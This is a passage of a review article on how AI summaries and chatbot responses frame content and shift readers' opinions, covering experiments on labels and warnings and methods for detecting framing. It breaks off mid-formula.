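A summary could mislead readers about how opinion is divided without containing a false sentence. Suppose 40 of the 50 comments in a thread on the Eastmere strike support the workers. A percentage breakdown would show 80% support. A narrative summary might read: "Commenters disagreed about the strike. Supporters pointed to three years without a pay rise, while critics blamed union leaders for rejecting an offer without a vote." Giving each side half a sentence frames the thread as balanced, and a reader could easily conclude that each side had half the comments.

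Which format is better depends on how readers should use the majority's view. The percentages describe the thread accurately, but people who comment online are not a representative sample of the public, and agreement among 40 strangers is a weak reason to change one's mind about a strike. The narrative summary removes the pressure to agree with the majority, but it does so by giving readers a mistaken picture of the thread.

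The result also suggests that opinion change is an incomplete measure of harm. Shu and colleagues treated larger shifts in opinion as a sign of more influence. By that standard, the narrative summary would look like the safest format in this experiment because it changed opinions less, even though it misled people about what they were reading. Researchers testing summaries of debates therefore need to measure what readers believe about the debate as well as what they think about the issue.

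According to the CHI 2026 map, the summaries had no significant effect on people's willingness to join the discussion, but the tone of the thread did. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in simulated social networks where participants could interact. AI summaries improved the quality of their comments without a systematic increase in toxicity, but reduced engagement. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because people may say they are willing to comment and then not do it.

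### What readers notice

Readers can discount a frame only if they notice it. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues at the University of Delaware (2026) studied what makes rewritten news seem biased. They used ChatGPT and Grok to rewrite a news article about local emergency managers who no longer count on help from FEMA, the US federal disaster agency. The rewrites were either neutral or extreme in tone, and either balanced or one-sided. Each of the four combinations had 45 readers, and another 45 people read the original. The study mostly measured how readers judged the article, such as how trustworthy or biased it seemed, along with their emotions and their agreement with it.

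Khatiwada and colleagues report in their abstract that extreme language made readers trust the article less and feel more negative emotions, while one-sidedness had subtler effects. Articles that gave both sides in extreme language seemed especially biased. They connect this to the hostile media effect, in which partisans see balanced coverage as biased against them.

This suggests that readers react more to heated wording than to missing viewpoints, but the paper's introduction reports the opposite, that tone produced "minimal changes" and framing had the more substantial influence on perceived bias. The study is therefore weak support for either view. If readers do react more to heated wording, a calm, one-sided article, which is the style of both Eastmere summaries, would attract little suspicion.

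The test of framing was not a strong one in any case. To check that their versions differed in balance, the researchers classified parts of each article as for, neutral or against, and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the article that takes stance i. An article with a single stance throughout has an entropy of 0, and one divided equally among the three stances has an entropy of 1.58. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided versions 1.30 and 1.22. A split of 60%, 30% and 10% gives 1.30, so the one-sided versions were still fairly mixed by this measure. (Entropy also ignores which stances are in the mix. Half neutral and half supportive text gets the same score as half supportive and half opposed.) The expert reviewers who compared three candidate articles gave this one the lowest score for clarity of framing, 5.5 out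 of 7, although they preferred it overall.

The sample was large enough to detect medium effects (a d of about 0.5) but could easily miss effects as small as those in the history experiments. The researchers recruited in batches, such as 45 people for one version. If each batch read only one version, the groups differed in when they took part as well as in what they read. Random assignment would have avoided this problem. As with the single default summary of the Seattle strike, the results may not apply to other texts.

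People may also misjudge which source influenced them. In the shopping experiment, participants consistently ranked the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even though the summary sometimes had more effect on their ratings. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance". The result suggests that asking people whether an AI summary affected them is a poor way to find out.

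### Switching sides and shifting position

Averages can hide a lot of change in individual answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tracked those changes. Each of its 304 US participants judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions taken from Reddit. They used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how likely a claim was to be true or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and rated the statement again. The slider skipped 50%, so everyone had to lean one way.

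Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from each answer, so that a positive number means agreement and a negative one disagreement. With x₁ for the answer before the AI response, x₂ for the answer after it, and a equal to +1 if the response supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it, their two measures are:

- Belief switch = 1 if x₁ × x₂ < 0, and 0 otherwise.
- Belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁).

Switching measures whether someone crossed the midpoint, while shift measures how far they moved towards the AI's position, with negative values for movement away from it.

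Suppose Ana and Ben judge the statement "The Eastmere strike was justified", and the AI response argues that it was not, so a = −1. Ana's confidence in the statement falls from 90% to 60%, or from +40 to +10. She has not switched sides, but her belief shift is 30. Ben's confidence falls from 55% to 45%, or from +5 to −5, so he has switched sides with a shift of 10. A study that counted only switches would record an effect on Ben but not on Ana, even though her shift was three times as large.

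Participants moved towards the AI by 15.4 points on average for factual claims and 10.9 points for opinions. The share who agreed with the AI rose from 63% to 80% for facts, where the AI was always right, and from 50% to 65% for opinions. There was no control group that answered twice without seeing an AI response, so some of this movement might have happened anyway.

The comparisons between types of response don't have this problem. The researchers varied the confidence of the wording while keeping the content the same. Hedged responses, with words such as "might", shifted beliefs by 10.6 points, plain ones by 15.6 and emphatic ones by 13.2. Plain wording also roughly doubled the odds of a switch compared with hedged wording, while emphatic wording had no significant effect on switching. The plain style, the most persuasive in this experiment, was also the models' default.

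Of the manipulations in these experiments, hedging comes closest to equivalence framing, in which only the words differ. But "might" also gives readers some information about how certain the answer is, so it isn't a pure case. If there is good reason for doubt, it is sensible for readers to change their beliefs less after a hedged response.

More detailed responses, with extra facts, statistics and citations, also changed people's views more. The paper gives an average shift of 11.6 points for both high and low detail, which must be a misprint, since the statistical model estimates a difference of 3.7 points. The averages for the other conditions imply an overall shift of about 13.1, so if 11.6 is the figure for low detail, the figure for high detail should be about 14.7. As with the search summaries, the difficulty is that a response with more evidence gives readers more reason to change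 their minds, whatever its framing.

In 19% of cases, participants moved away from the AI's position. Some had misread the response, and the share fell to 12% when Wu and colleagues used the position participants thought the AI had taken. These moves away from the AI are a reason to be careful with small averages like the 0.1-point shift in the strike experiment. Such a shift could mean that almost nobody moved much, or that many people moved in both directions and slightly more moved left.

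### The five experiments compared

Only Xu and colleagues report effects on the same scale as those for the history summaries. The other results are in different units or, for the Delaware study, include conflicting accounts of which factor mattered more.

| Study | Design | Comparison text | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 people; search pages with a summary of benefits or harms | The same page without a summary | Attitude to a health practice, intention, policy support | Attitude: d = 0.25 (benefits), −0.27 (harms); policy: 0.04 (not significant), −0.23 |
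| Govers and colleagues | 144 people; simulated threads with a percentage breakdown or narrative summary | The comments alone | Opinion on the topic, perceived balance of the thread | Percentages: more conformity; narratives: false impression of balance, less opinion change |
| Khatiwada and colleagues | 180 people; one news article rewritten in four versions | The original article (45 people) | Trust, perceived bias, emotion | Extreme tone: less trust, according to the abstract; effect of one-sidedness unclear |
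| Alessa and colleagues | 70 people; summaries chosen for extreme changes in sentiment | The original reviews | Stated willingness to buy | 84% with summaries, 52% with reviews |
| Wu and colleagues | 304 people; 24 statements each, with AI responses that varied in detail and confidence | None; each person's earlier answer, and responses in other styles | Belief switch, belief shift | Shift of 15.4 points on facts, 10.9 on opinions; 15.6 with plain wording, 10.6 with hedged |

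## Whether labels, warnings and distrust weaken the effect

Readers may not notice the slant in a calm, accurate text, so someone else may have to point it out. The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and bills in the US Congress have proposed similar rules. A label usually states only that an AI wrote the text. Other messages warn that AI text may be biased, or name the side it favours. Researchers have tested all three kinds of message, and found that some had no detectable effect on opinion while others cut the AI's influence by a quarter or more.

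### Labels that say an AI wrote the text

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about its author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no significant difference, although about 95% of those who saw it believed it. Compared with no label, the data are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point loss of persuasion to a 2.0-point gain, so any loss was less than a fifth of the average effect. However, the word "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that a plainer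 label would cause.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also varied how one-sided the text was. They showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether they work or not) on a page that looked like BBC News. About half read a version that gave only the benefits, and the others read one that also gave critics' objections, such as the cost. About half of each group also saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article.

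| Outcome | Effect of the label | Effect of one-sided text | Change in the one-sided effect when the label was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy (1–5) | −0.163 | −0.101 | +0.023 (not significant) |
| Interest in the policy (1–4) | −0.096 | +0.114 | +0.140 |
| Support for the policy (1–5) | −0.022 (not significant) | +0.306 | +0.015 (not significant) |
| Concern about misinformation (1–5) | −0.014 (not significant) | +0.066 (not significant) | +0.049 (not significant) |

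The label made the article seem slightly less accurate but did not change support for the policy. The one-sided article raised support by 0.306 points compared with the balanced one, a d of roughly 0.25 based on the paper's standard errors. The search experiment by Xu and colleagues lacked this comparison with a balanced text but found an effect of about the same size. The one-sided article persuaded readers even though they rated it as slightly less accurate than the balanced one.

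The label did not measurably reduce the one-sided article's effect on support. But the estimate is imprecise, and the label could have removed up to about half of that effect without the experiment detecting it.

The label lowered interest in the balanced article by 0.164 points but barely changed interest in the one-sided article. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt suggest that labelling may help people judge a one-sided text more objectively, but this is hard to reconcile with a label that mainly reduced interest in the balanced one. They hadn't predicted the result, and it is not statistically significant without the survey weights, so it may well be due to chance.

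The label lowered perceived accuracy by only 0.083 points among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, compared with 0.243 points among everyone else. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of the public had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the effect may be smaller now. In the history experiment by Karell and colleagues, labels made no difference to recall.

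### Writing with a biased tool

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants on autocomplete, which puts AI text into people's own sentences. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and could accept each one by pressing the tab key.

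People who saw the autocomplete suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. That is several times the 0.1-point shift from GPT-4o's default history summaries, but the comparison overstates autocomplete's relative influence, because the suggestions were direct arguments for one answer to the question that the researchers then asked, whereas the summaries only described an event.

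A third group read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people working the biased views into their own writing. Timing could also matter, because people saw the list before they wrote and the suggestions while they were writing.

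Suppose someone writing to a newspaper about the Eastmere strike types "In my view" and the tool suggests "union leaders should have to ballot their members before they reject an offer." A reader who meets that opinion in an article can attribute it to the journalist, but a letter-writer who presses tab has said it themselves. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the effect on the writer. People may adjust their attitude to match what they have written, they may infer their attitude from it, or the arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily.

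About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They may have put the AI's ideas into their own words, or reading the suggestions may have been enough.

The second experiment tested warnings. Its 1,097 participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, and then wrote with suggestions from GPT-4 about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. Some received a warning about the tool's bias before they wrote, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions.

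Accounts of the warning differ. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likens it to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says the team told participants that the AI would be, or had been, biased. The difference matters because a disclaimer about mistakes gives people no reason to look for bias. If Naaman's description is right, the warning's failure probably has to do with the act of writing, since a warning about the AI gives writers little reason to doubt an argument they regard as their own. Williams-Ceci stresses that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

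### Telling people the model favours the other party

A more pointed message did weaken the AI's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue persuasively but truthfully for the economists' view.

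Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message and a quarter saw a general note about AI bias. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, left for Republicans and right for Democrats. The strong version of this message added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photo of him with a politician from the opposing party.

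| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| General note about bias | about −1.17 | not significant |
| Model leans towards the other party, light version | −0.93 | 23% |
| Model leans towards the other party, strong version | −0.86 | 28% |

Even with the strong message, most of the persuasion remained. The percentage reductions may be somewhat understated, however, because the researchers selected people who agreed with a misconception, and some of them would have given a milder answer the second time without any conversation. If this drift accounted for 0.2 points of the change in each group, the strong message would have reduced the persuasion due to the conversation from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34%.

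The general note's failure is weak evidence that general warnings do not work, because most of the note is reassuring. The preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) prints it in full. The note describes "diverse datasets", balanced responses and companies' efforts to reduce bias before advising readers not to treat the AI as a definitive source.

After the strong message, people wrote more and argued more. How much they had trusted AI beforehand made no detectable difference to the message's effect.

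The model's arguments were meant to correct mistakes, so resisting them left more people with their misconceptions. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% abandoned it completely when they saw no message, compared with 22.1% when they saw the strong message. That is about 12 fewer corrections per 100 people, assuming the economists are right. The strong message also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots (d = −0.10) and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their views again (d = −0.20).

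The distrust also did not depend on whether the argument fit the slant that the message described. The effect persisted whether or not the misconception matched the participant's party. For instance, a Republican who favoured rent control would have heard the economists' case against it from a model that the message had called left-leaning. That case is not a typical left-wing argument, so someone correcting for a left-wing slant should have found it more convincing. The participants instead seem to have discounted the source regardless of the argument.

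### Why some general warnings work

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a large effect from a warning that didn't mention a political party. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their minds, either GPT-4.1 on housing policy or Grok 4.5 on one of fifteen political questions. The warning explained that people can prompt models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may select information to emphasise one side, which is close to a plain-language definition of emphasis framing. It reduced the shift in opinion by 46%, or by 48% when the analysis includes a more specific version of the warning.

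The estimate that the warnings cut the shift by about half is uncertain. The warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, and the average shift without a warning was 8.42 points. Those figures imply a reduction of about a quarter, but that isn't accurate either, because the two averages weight the experiments differently. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also weakens accurate corrections.

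The specific warning told people which way the model would argue. It reduced the shift by 3.50 points, compared with 3.23 for the general warning in the same experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Study | What the message told people | Setting | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote it | Reading a message | None detected |
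| Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt | An AI wrote it | Reading an article | None detected |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | It may be biased | Writing with autocomplete | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, general note | It may be biased, but developers work to prevent this | Conversation | None detected |
| Orchinik and Rand, general warning | It may be biased, and people can prompt it to persuade | Conversation | 46% lower |
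| Orchinik and Rand, specific warning | The same, and which side it will argue for | Conversation | Similar to the general warning |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, partisan messages | It favours the party you oppose | Conversation | 23% to 28% lower |

Labels made no difference to opinions, which is unsurprising because knowing that an AI wrote a text gives a reader no reason to think it is one-sided. The effective messages all gave people a reason to suspect an agenda, whether a party's or that of someone who had written the AI's instructions. Readers don't seem to need to know which side the AI favours, since the general warning also worked. The autocomplete result fits this explanation only if the warning in that study was a mild disclaimer or if people are harder to protect when they are writing.

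The effective messages also all came before a conversation, where a suspicious person can argue back. Latent bias would usually reach people through a single accurate account of an event, and none of these experiments tested a warning given before reading one. A warning about hidden instructions would also be misleading there, because latent bias can occur without them.

### Suspicion without the missing facts

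People can trust a source less and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A warning banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it but did not significantly change how far they thought they were in the right.

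The paper's title draws too sharp a contrast. The warnings significantly lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity (d = 0.11). They lowered people's belief that they were right by nearly as much (d = 0.08 or 0.09), though that reduction was not statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a reduction in that belief of up to about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. Such warnings may therefore help a little.

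Noticing bias without being warned about it may not help much either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants who recognised the bias shifted their views no less than those who didn't, though those who said they knew more about AI shifted theirs slightly less. Both findings are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if someone pointed the bias out or taught people about AI.

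Warnings also don't supply the facts that are missing when a text frames events by omission. A reader warned that Summary B favours the employer can hold back from blaming the union's leaders, but needs another source to learn that the company cancelled a meeting.

Labels may be more useful than their effect on opinion suggests, because they can prompt readers to check sources. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Readers checked sources more often when the disclosure was more detailed. The detailed disclosure also lowered trust and subscriptions, while the one-line disclosure had little effect on either.

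## Detecting framing in a generated text

A warning can't supply the facts a text leaves out, so researchers have also looked for ways to detect framing in the text. These methods can screen thousands of summaries with little effort, but as Entman warned, finding a frame doesn't show that it influenced anyone.

For decades, human coders read each article and followed a written codebook to record which frames they found. One well-known result is the Media Frames Corpus (2015), a collection of US newspaper articles on issues such as immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. According to *Decoding News Narratives* (Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2024), the corpus's coders chose among 14 dimensions, such as "cultural identity", and reached an agreement of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect. Critics object that such broad dimensions are closer to topics than to frames. For instance, both summaries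 of the Eastmere strike might count as "economic", although they blame opposite sides.

### Counting changes of sentiment

Alessa and colleagues, who ran the purchase experiment with AI summaries of reviews, measured framing by comparing the tone of a summary with the tone of its source. They had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The score is the share of pairs in which the two labels differ:

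φ = (1/n) Σ I(cᵢ ≠ sᵢ),

where n is the number of pairs, cᵢ is the label of source i, sᵢ is the label of its summary, and I equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

In the final paper by Alessa and colleagues, the score is 26.42%, the average of the rates for six models on two kinds of text. The average was about 30% for interviews and 22% for reviews. According to figures that Alessa and colleagues gave their reviewers, the two newest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, changed the sentiment of 46% and 42% of the interviews, while the four older models changed 22% to 26%.

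The formula ignores the direction of a change. A summary that makes a negative text neutral counts the same as one that makes a neutral text negative, so a high score does not necessarily mean slant. The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) breaks the changes down by type. Adding up the changes that made the text more positive, and separately those that made it more negative, shows their overall direction.

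| Model and source | Sentiment changed | More positive | More negative | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, reviews | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | −0.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% | −13.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, interviews | 24.8% | 14.2% | 10.6% | +3.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8% | +6.6 |

GPT-3.5-turbo changed the sentiment of about one review in six but showed almost no overall lean towards positive or negative. Phi-3-mini's summaries were less positive than the reviews overall, mostly because it made positive reviews neutral. Changes from negative or neutral to positive, which Alessa and colleagues picked for the purchase experiment, made up only about 4% of each older model's review summaries. Even a consistent lean towards positive language would not be political slant, because a cheerful account of a strike can favour either side.

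Some of the changes in framing don't distort the original text. In one example, a buyer praises a tablet's apps and custom home pages, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and returns it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the apps and customisation, most of the complaints, and the return. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a change of framing, though most readers would probably call the summary fair.

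Sentiment labels also don't detect omission or blame. A judge could easily label the full story of the Eastmere strike, Summary A and Summary B all as negative. Both summaries would then pass, although A leaves out the 4% offer and B leaves out the cancelled meeting.

The judge's own mistakes also inflate the score. Alessa and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 500 reviews and found that it matched the buyer's star rating in 92% of cases. But each comparison uses two labels, so if the judge made independent mistakes on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary had changed the framing. Three of the four models in the first version scored between 14.5% and 16% on reviews. Some of those changes must be real, because the mistakes are probably not independent: a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is hard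 to classify. But the test gives little indication of how many are real. It also had the judge guess a rating from 1 to 5 rather than classify a text's framing, as it did in the actual measurement, and it included no interviews.

One peer reviewer of the paper objected that nobody can tell whether these rates are high without human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues accepted that their study doesn't settle this. They replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers are not feasible, so the relevant question is whether the models' biases are acceptable.

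### Relying on the start of the source

A summary can also tilt a story by drawing mostly on one part of it. To measure this, Alessa and colleagues split each source into three equal parts. They then used a model that represents texts as lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, to compare the summary with each part. A summary counts as over-reliant on the start if

similarity to the first third > similarity to the middle third + 0.05.

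In the final paper, 10.12% of summaries met this condition. The two newest models again had the highest rates, 13% to 24%, compared with 4% to 8% for the others.

This score leaves out the last third of the source, and Alessa and colleagues describe the 0.05 threshold as a simple heuristic. A bigger problem is that, for many texts, a good summary should resemble the start. Interviews, for example, often open by introducing their subject. Alessa and colleagues argue that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, disagreed, writing that if this were true "there would be no point in summarization".

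A better test keeps the content the same and changes only its order. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one for, one neutral and one against), with each set presented in all six possible orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, while the second and third positions did not differ. Because every article appeared in every position, the articles' content can't explain the result. A news service that always put the same outlet first could therefore unintentionally give that outlet's framing extra weight.

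Alessa and colleagues also tested 18 methods for reducing the problems they had measured. Three targeted false statements, and the other 15 ranged from a prompt asking the model to be unbiased to changes in how it chooses each word. No method was effective in all cases, according to UC San Diego. The paper's first version reports results for those 15 methods on three models and two kinds of text, and only one of the 90 combinations lowered the score for reliance on the start of the text.

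In one method, the model summarised the beginning, middle and end of the source separately and then joined the results. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, this made the summaries more similar to all three parts of the source, as intended, but the share that over-relied on the start rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Another method shuffled the source's sentences at random, and the share was still 11.5%. If the researchers compared those summaries with the source in its original order, the score must partly reflect something other than position, because the model's input no longer showed which sentences had come first.

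The results for sentiment were mixed. Several methods reduced how often Phi-3-mini's summaries changed the sentiment of reviews, from 34.5% to about 23%. Making negative words less likely lowered Llama-3-8B's rate on reviews only slightly, from 14.5% to 13.6%, and raised it on interviews from 21.9% to 24.9%. It is also an odd remedy, because suppressing negative words pushes every summary in the same direction.

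### Asking a jury of models

The May 2026 version of Pastorino and Moosavi's *Frame In, Frame Out* covers 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC articles. Three models vote on whether each summary is framed. In the first version, from 2025, the three models were GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The jury's prompt comes from earlier tests by Pastorino and colleagues on news headlines. The most accurate version in those tests included eight labelled examples and asked for an explanation with each answer. The prompt presents a text without a source, so a judge can recognise loaded wording or one-sided emphasis but cannot identify missing facts.

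To check the jury, Pastorino and Moosavi compared its votes with expert labels for 320 summaries. Where the jury had voted "framed", the expert label agreed 77.8% of the time. Where it had voted "not framed", the expert label was nevertheless "framed" 16.3% of the time. They use these two figures as weights to correct the jury's count. If r is the share of summaries that the jury marks as framed, then

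calibrated rate = 0.778 × r + 0.163 × (1 − r).

Suppose the jury marks 60 of 100 summaries as framed. By the expert's standard, about 46.7 of those 60 and about 6.5 of the other 40 are probably framed, which gives a calibrated rate of 53.2%.

This method is a sensible way to estimate an average, but it can mislead when systems differ widely. The calibrated rate always falls between 16.3% and 77.8%, so a system that framed none of its summaries would still get a rate of at least 16.3%.

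Pastorino and Moosavi also apply the same two weights to every system, which assumes that a "framed" vote is equally reliable for all of them. That assumption fails if some systems frame far more often than others, because false alarms make up a larger share of the "framed" votes when framing is rare, just as many positive tests for a rare disease are wrong. If the jury marked half of the 320 summaries as framed, which fits the agreement that Pastorino and Moosavi report, it would have caught about 83% of the framed summaries and wrongly flagged about 21% of the rest.

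With those error rates, the jury would flag 27% of the summaries from a system that truly frames 10%, and the calibrated rate would be 33%. For a system that truly frames 90%, the calibrated rate would be 63%, so a real gap of 80 points would shrink to 30. The correction keeps the systems in the same order but makes them look much more alike than they are.

The jury agreed with the expert labels at a kappa of 0.616, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With evenly split labels, that means agreeing on about 81% of summaries. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.60 for the Media Frames Corpus, because choosing among 14 dimensions is harder than answering yes or no. To judge whether models now match human coders, we would also need to know how often two experts agree with each other, which the 0.616 does not measure. If they often disagreed, no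 jury could agree closely with both.

### What the jury found

The first version of *Frame In, Frame Out* reports the jury's votes without the correction. Political news had the highest rates of framing in both human-written and AI summaries. Business and crime also had high rates, while health and science had the lowest among human-written summaries. On all six topics, models used as released, without further training on news summaries, produced framed summaries more often than the human writers did.

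Results for a single system on a single topic are less certain. The 27 systems average about 570 summaries each. If each system's summaries were spread evenly over six topics, each rate would be based on about 95 summaries and have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, before counting any mistakes by the jury.

Older, smaller models such as T5 and BART produced less framing than large ones such as GPT-4 and Claude, and often less than the human writers. Within a model family, however, larger models tended to produce somewhat less framing than smaller ones (a correlation of −0.44). Comparing T5 with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of size, because model families also differ in many other ways, including their training data. The comparison within families is more informative, but the correlation is only moderate.

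Further training may explain part of the difference between families. Some of the T5 and BART models were trained further on the same collection of BBC summaries, and models with this training had framing rates 8 to 19 points lower than those without it. Applying the calibration weights would reduce that gap to 5 to 12 points. A plausible reason for the gap is that the models with further training had learned to imitate the BBC's one-sentence summaries.

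Pastorino and Moosavi also found that framed texts tended to be longer, though length explained less than 4% of the variation. The paper gives average lengths of 147 and 83 words, which can't be right for one-sentence summaries. These figures are probably character counts.

One of Pastorino and Moosavi's examples shows how hard the labels can be to defend. The BBC's summary of an article on basking sharks says that tagging them has given "valuable insights" into their behaviour. GPT-3's summary says that several sharks arriving in Scottish waters over three summers were tagged. Pastorino and Moosavi label the BBC's summary unframed and GPT-3's framed, on the grounds that GPT-3's presents tagging as a possible danger to the sharks. One could equally argue the reverse, since only the BBC's summary contains a judgement about the research.

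All of the summaries come from older systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. The results show what the method can measure, but they may not describe the models people use in late 2026.

### When judges mistake emotion for framing

A vote among three jurors helps only if they make different mistakes, and all three jurors in the first version came from OpenAI. Pastorino and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 tended to treat emotional language as framing, a mistake the three jurors might share. For example, GPT-4 marked a headline introducing the names of people killed in mass shootings as framed because the headline evoked "empathy and sadness". GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 did not make this mistake with that headline, which is some evidence that a mixed jury would be better. If one system writes more emotionally than another, the jury could rate its text as more framed for that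 reason alone, and a single set of weights would not correct the error.

The judges' accuracy also depended on the test. On headlines about US gun violence, GPT-4 was right at most 67% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the more common answer. On 157 headlines about varied topics, it reached 80%, compared with 53% for the more common answer. The second test may have been easier. Its framed headlines came from a website that collects examples of framing and its unframed ones came from mainstream outlets, so a judge could do well by recognising striking headlines.

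Small changes to the prompt also affected GPT-4's performance. When Pastorino and colleagues reworded a prompt that didn't define framing, the model's F1 score (a measure that combines the share of framed headlines it caught with the share of its "framed" answers that were right) fell from 65 to 47. The drop was smaller when the prompt included a definition.

Pastorino and colleagues then reviewed 1,300 of the gun violence headlines by hand and picked out 134 whose labels were doubtful. GPT-4 matched only 20% of those labels, compared with 78% in a set of clear cases. Random guessing would have matched about half of the doubtful labels. GPT-4 scored lower partly because the researchers had selected headlines whose labels looked wrong. For example, all three models classified a headline about Muslim Americans raising money for victims of a synagogue shooting as unframed, although the original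 coders had marked it as framed. The researchers therefore suggest using agreement between models to find labels that people should check again. When a jury is validated against human labels, part of its apparent error may be error in those labels.

Agreement between two automatic systems is weaker evidence still. Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, used the sentiment of Albanian news articles as a sign of framing. They compared labels from Google's Gemma 4 with those from GDELT, an automated news database, and the two agreed on 59% or 62% of articles, depending on the prompt. Because the study had no human labels to test against, it could not show which system was right when they disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed. Hoxha and Qirici also cite experiments in which models gave identical phrases a different tone after researchers swapped the politicians'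 names, so a model used to detect slant could itself be biased. They argue against relying on a single score, and separate an outlet's general tone from its treatment of individual people and its choice of events to cover.

### Looking for missing facts

Omission is the hardest kind of framing to detect, because the text contains nothing to point to. *MABPD* (2026) describes a system in which several model agents debate whether a news article is biased. The system classified about 85% of 4,121 articles correctly. In a sample of 100 biased articles that it missed, 46 were cases of omission and 32 of selective sourcing. The paper attributes these errors to a model's inability to recognise what is missing without outside knowledge, and suggests letting the system look up other sources.

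When the source is available, a detector can test whether a summary reflects a particular fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) does this by altering the fact in the source and leaving the summary unchanged. Suppose the source on the Eastmere strike says that the company cancelled a meeting with the union. The method replaces "cancelled" with "attended" and uses a language model to calculate the probability of each summary given the original source and given the altered one. Summary A mentions the cancelled talks, so its probability should fall when the source is altered, while the probability of Summary B, which doesn't mention them, should barely change.

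The probability of a summary S given a source X is averaged over its T tokens (words or parts of words):

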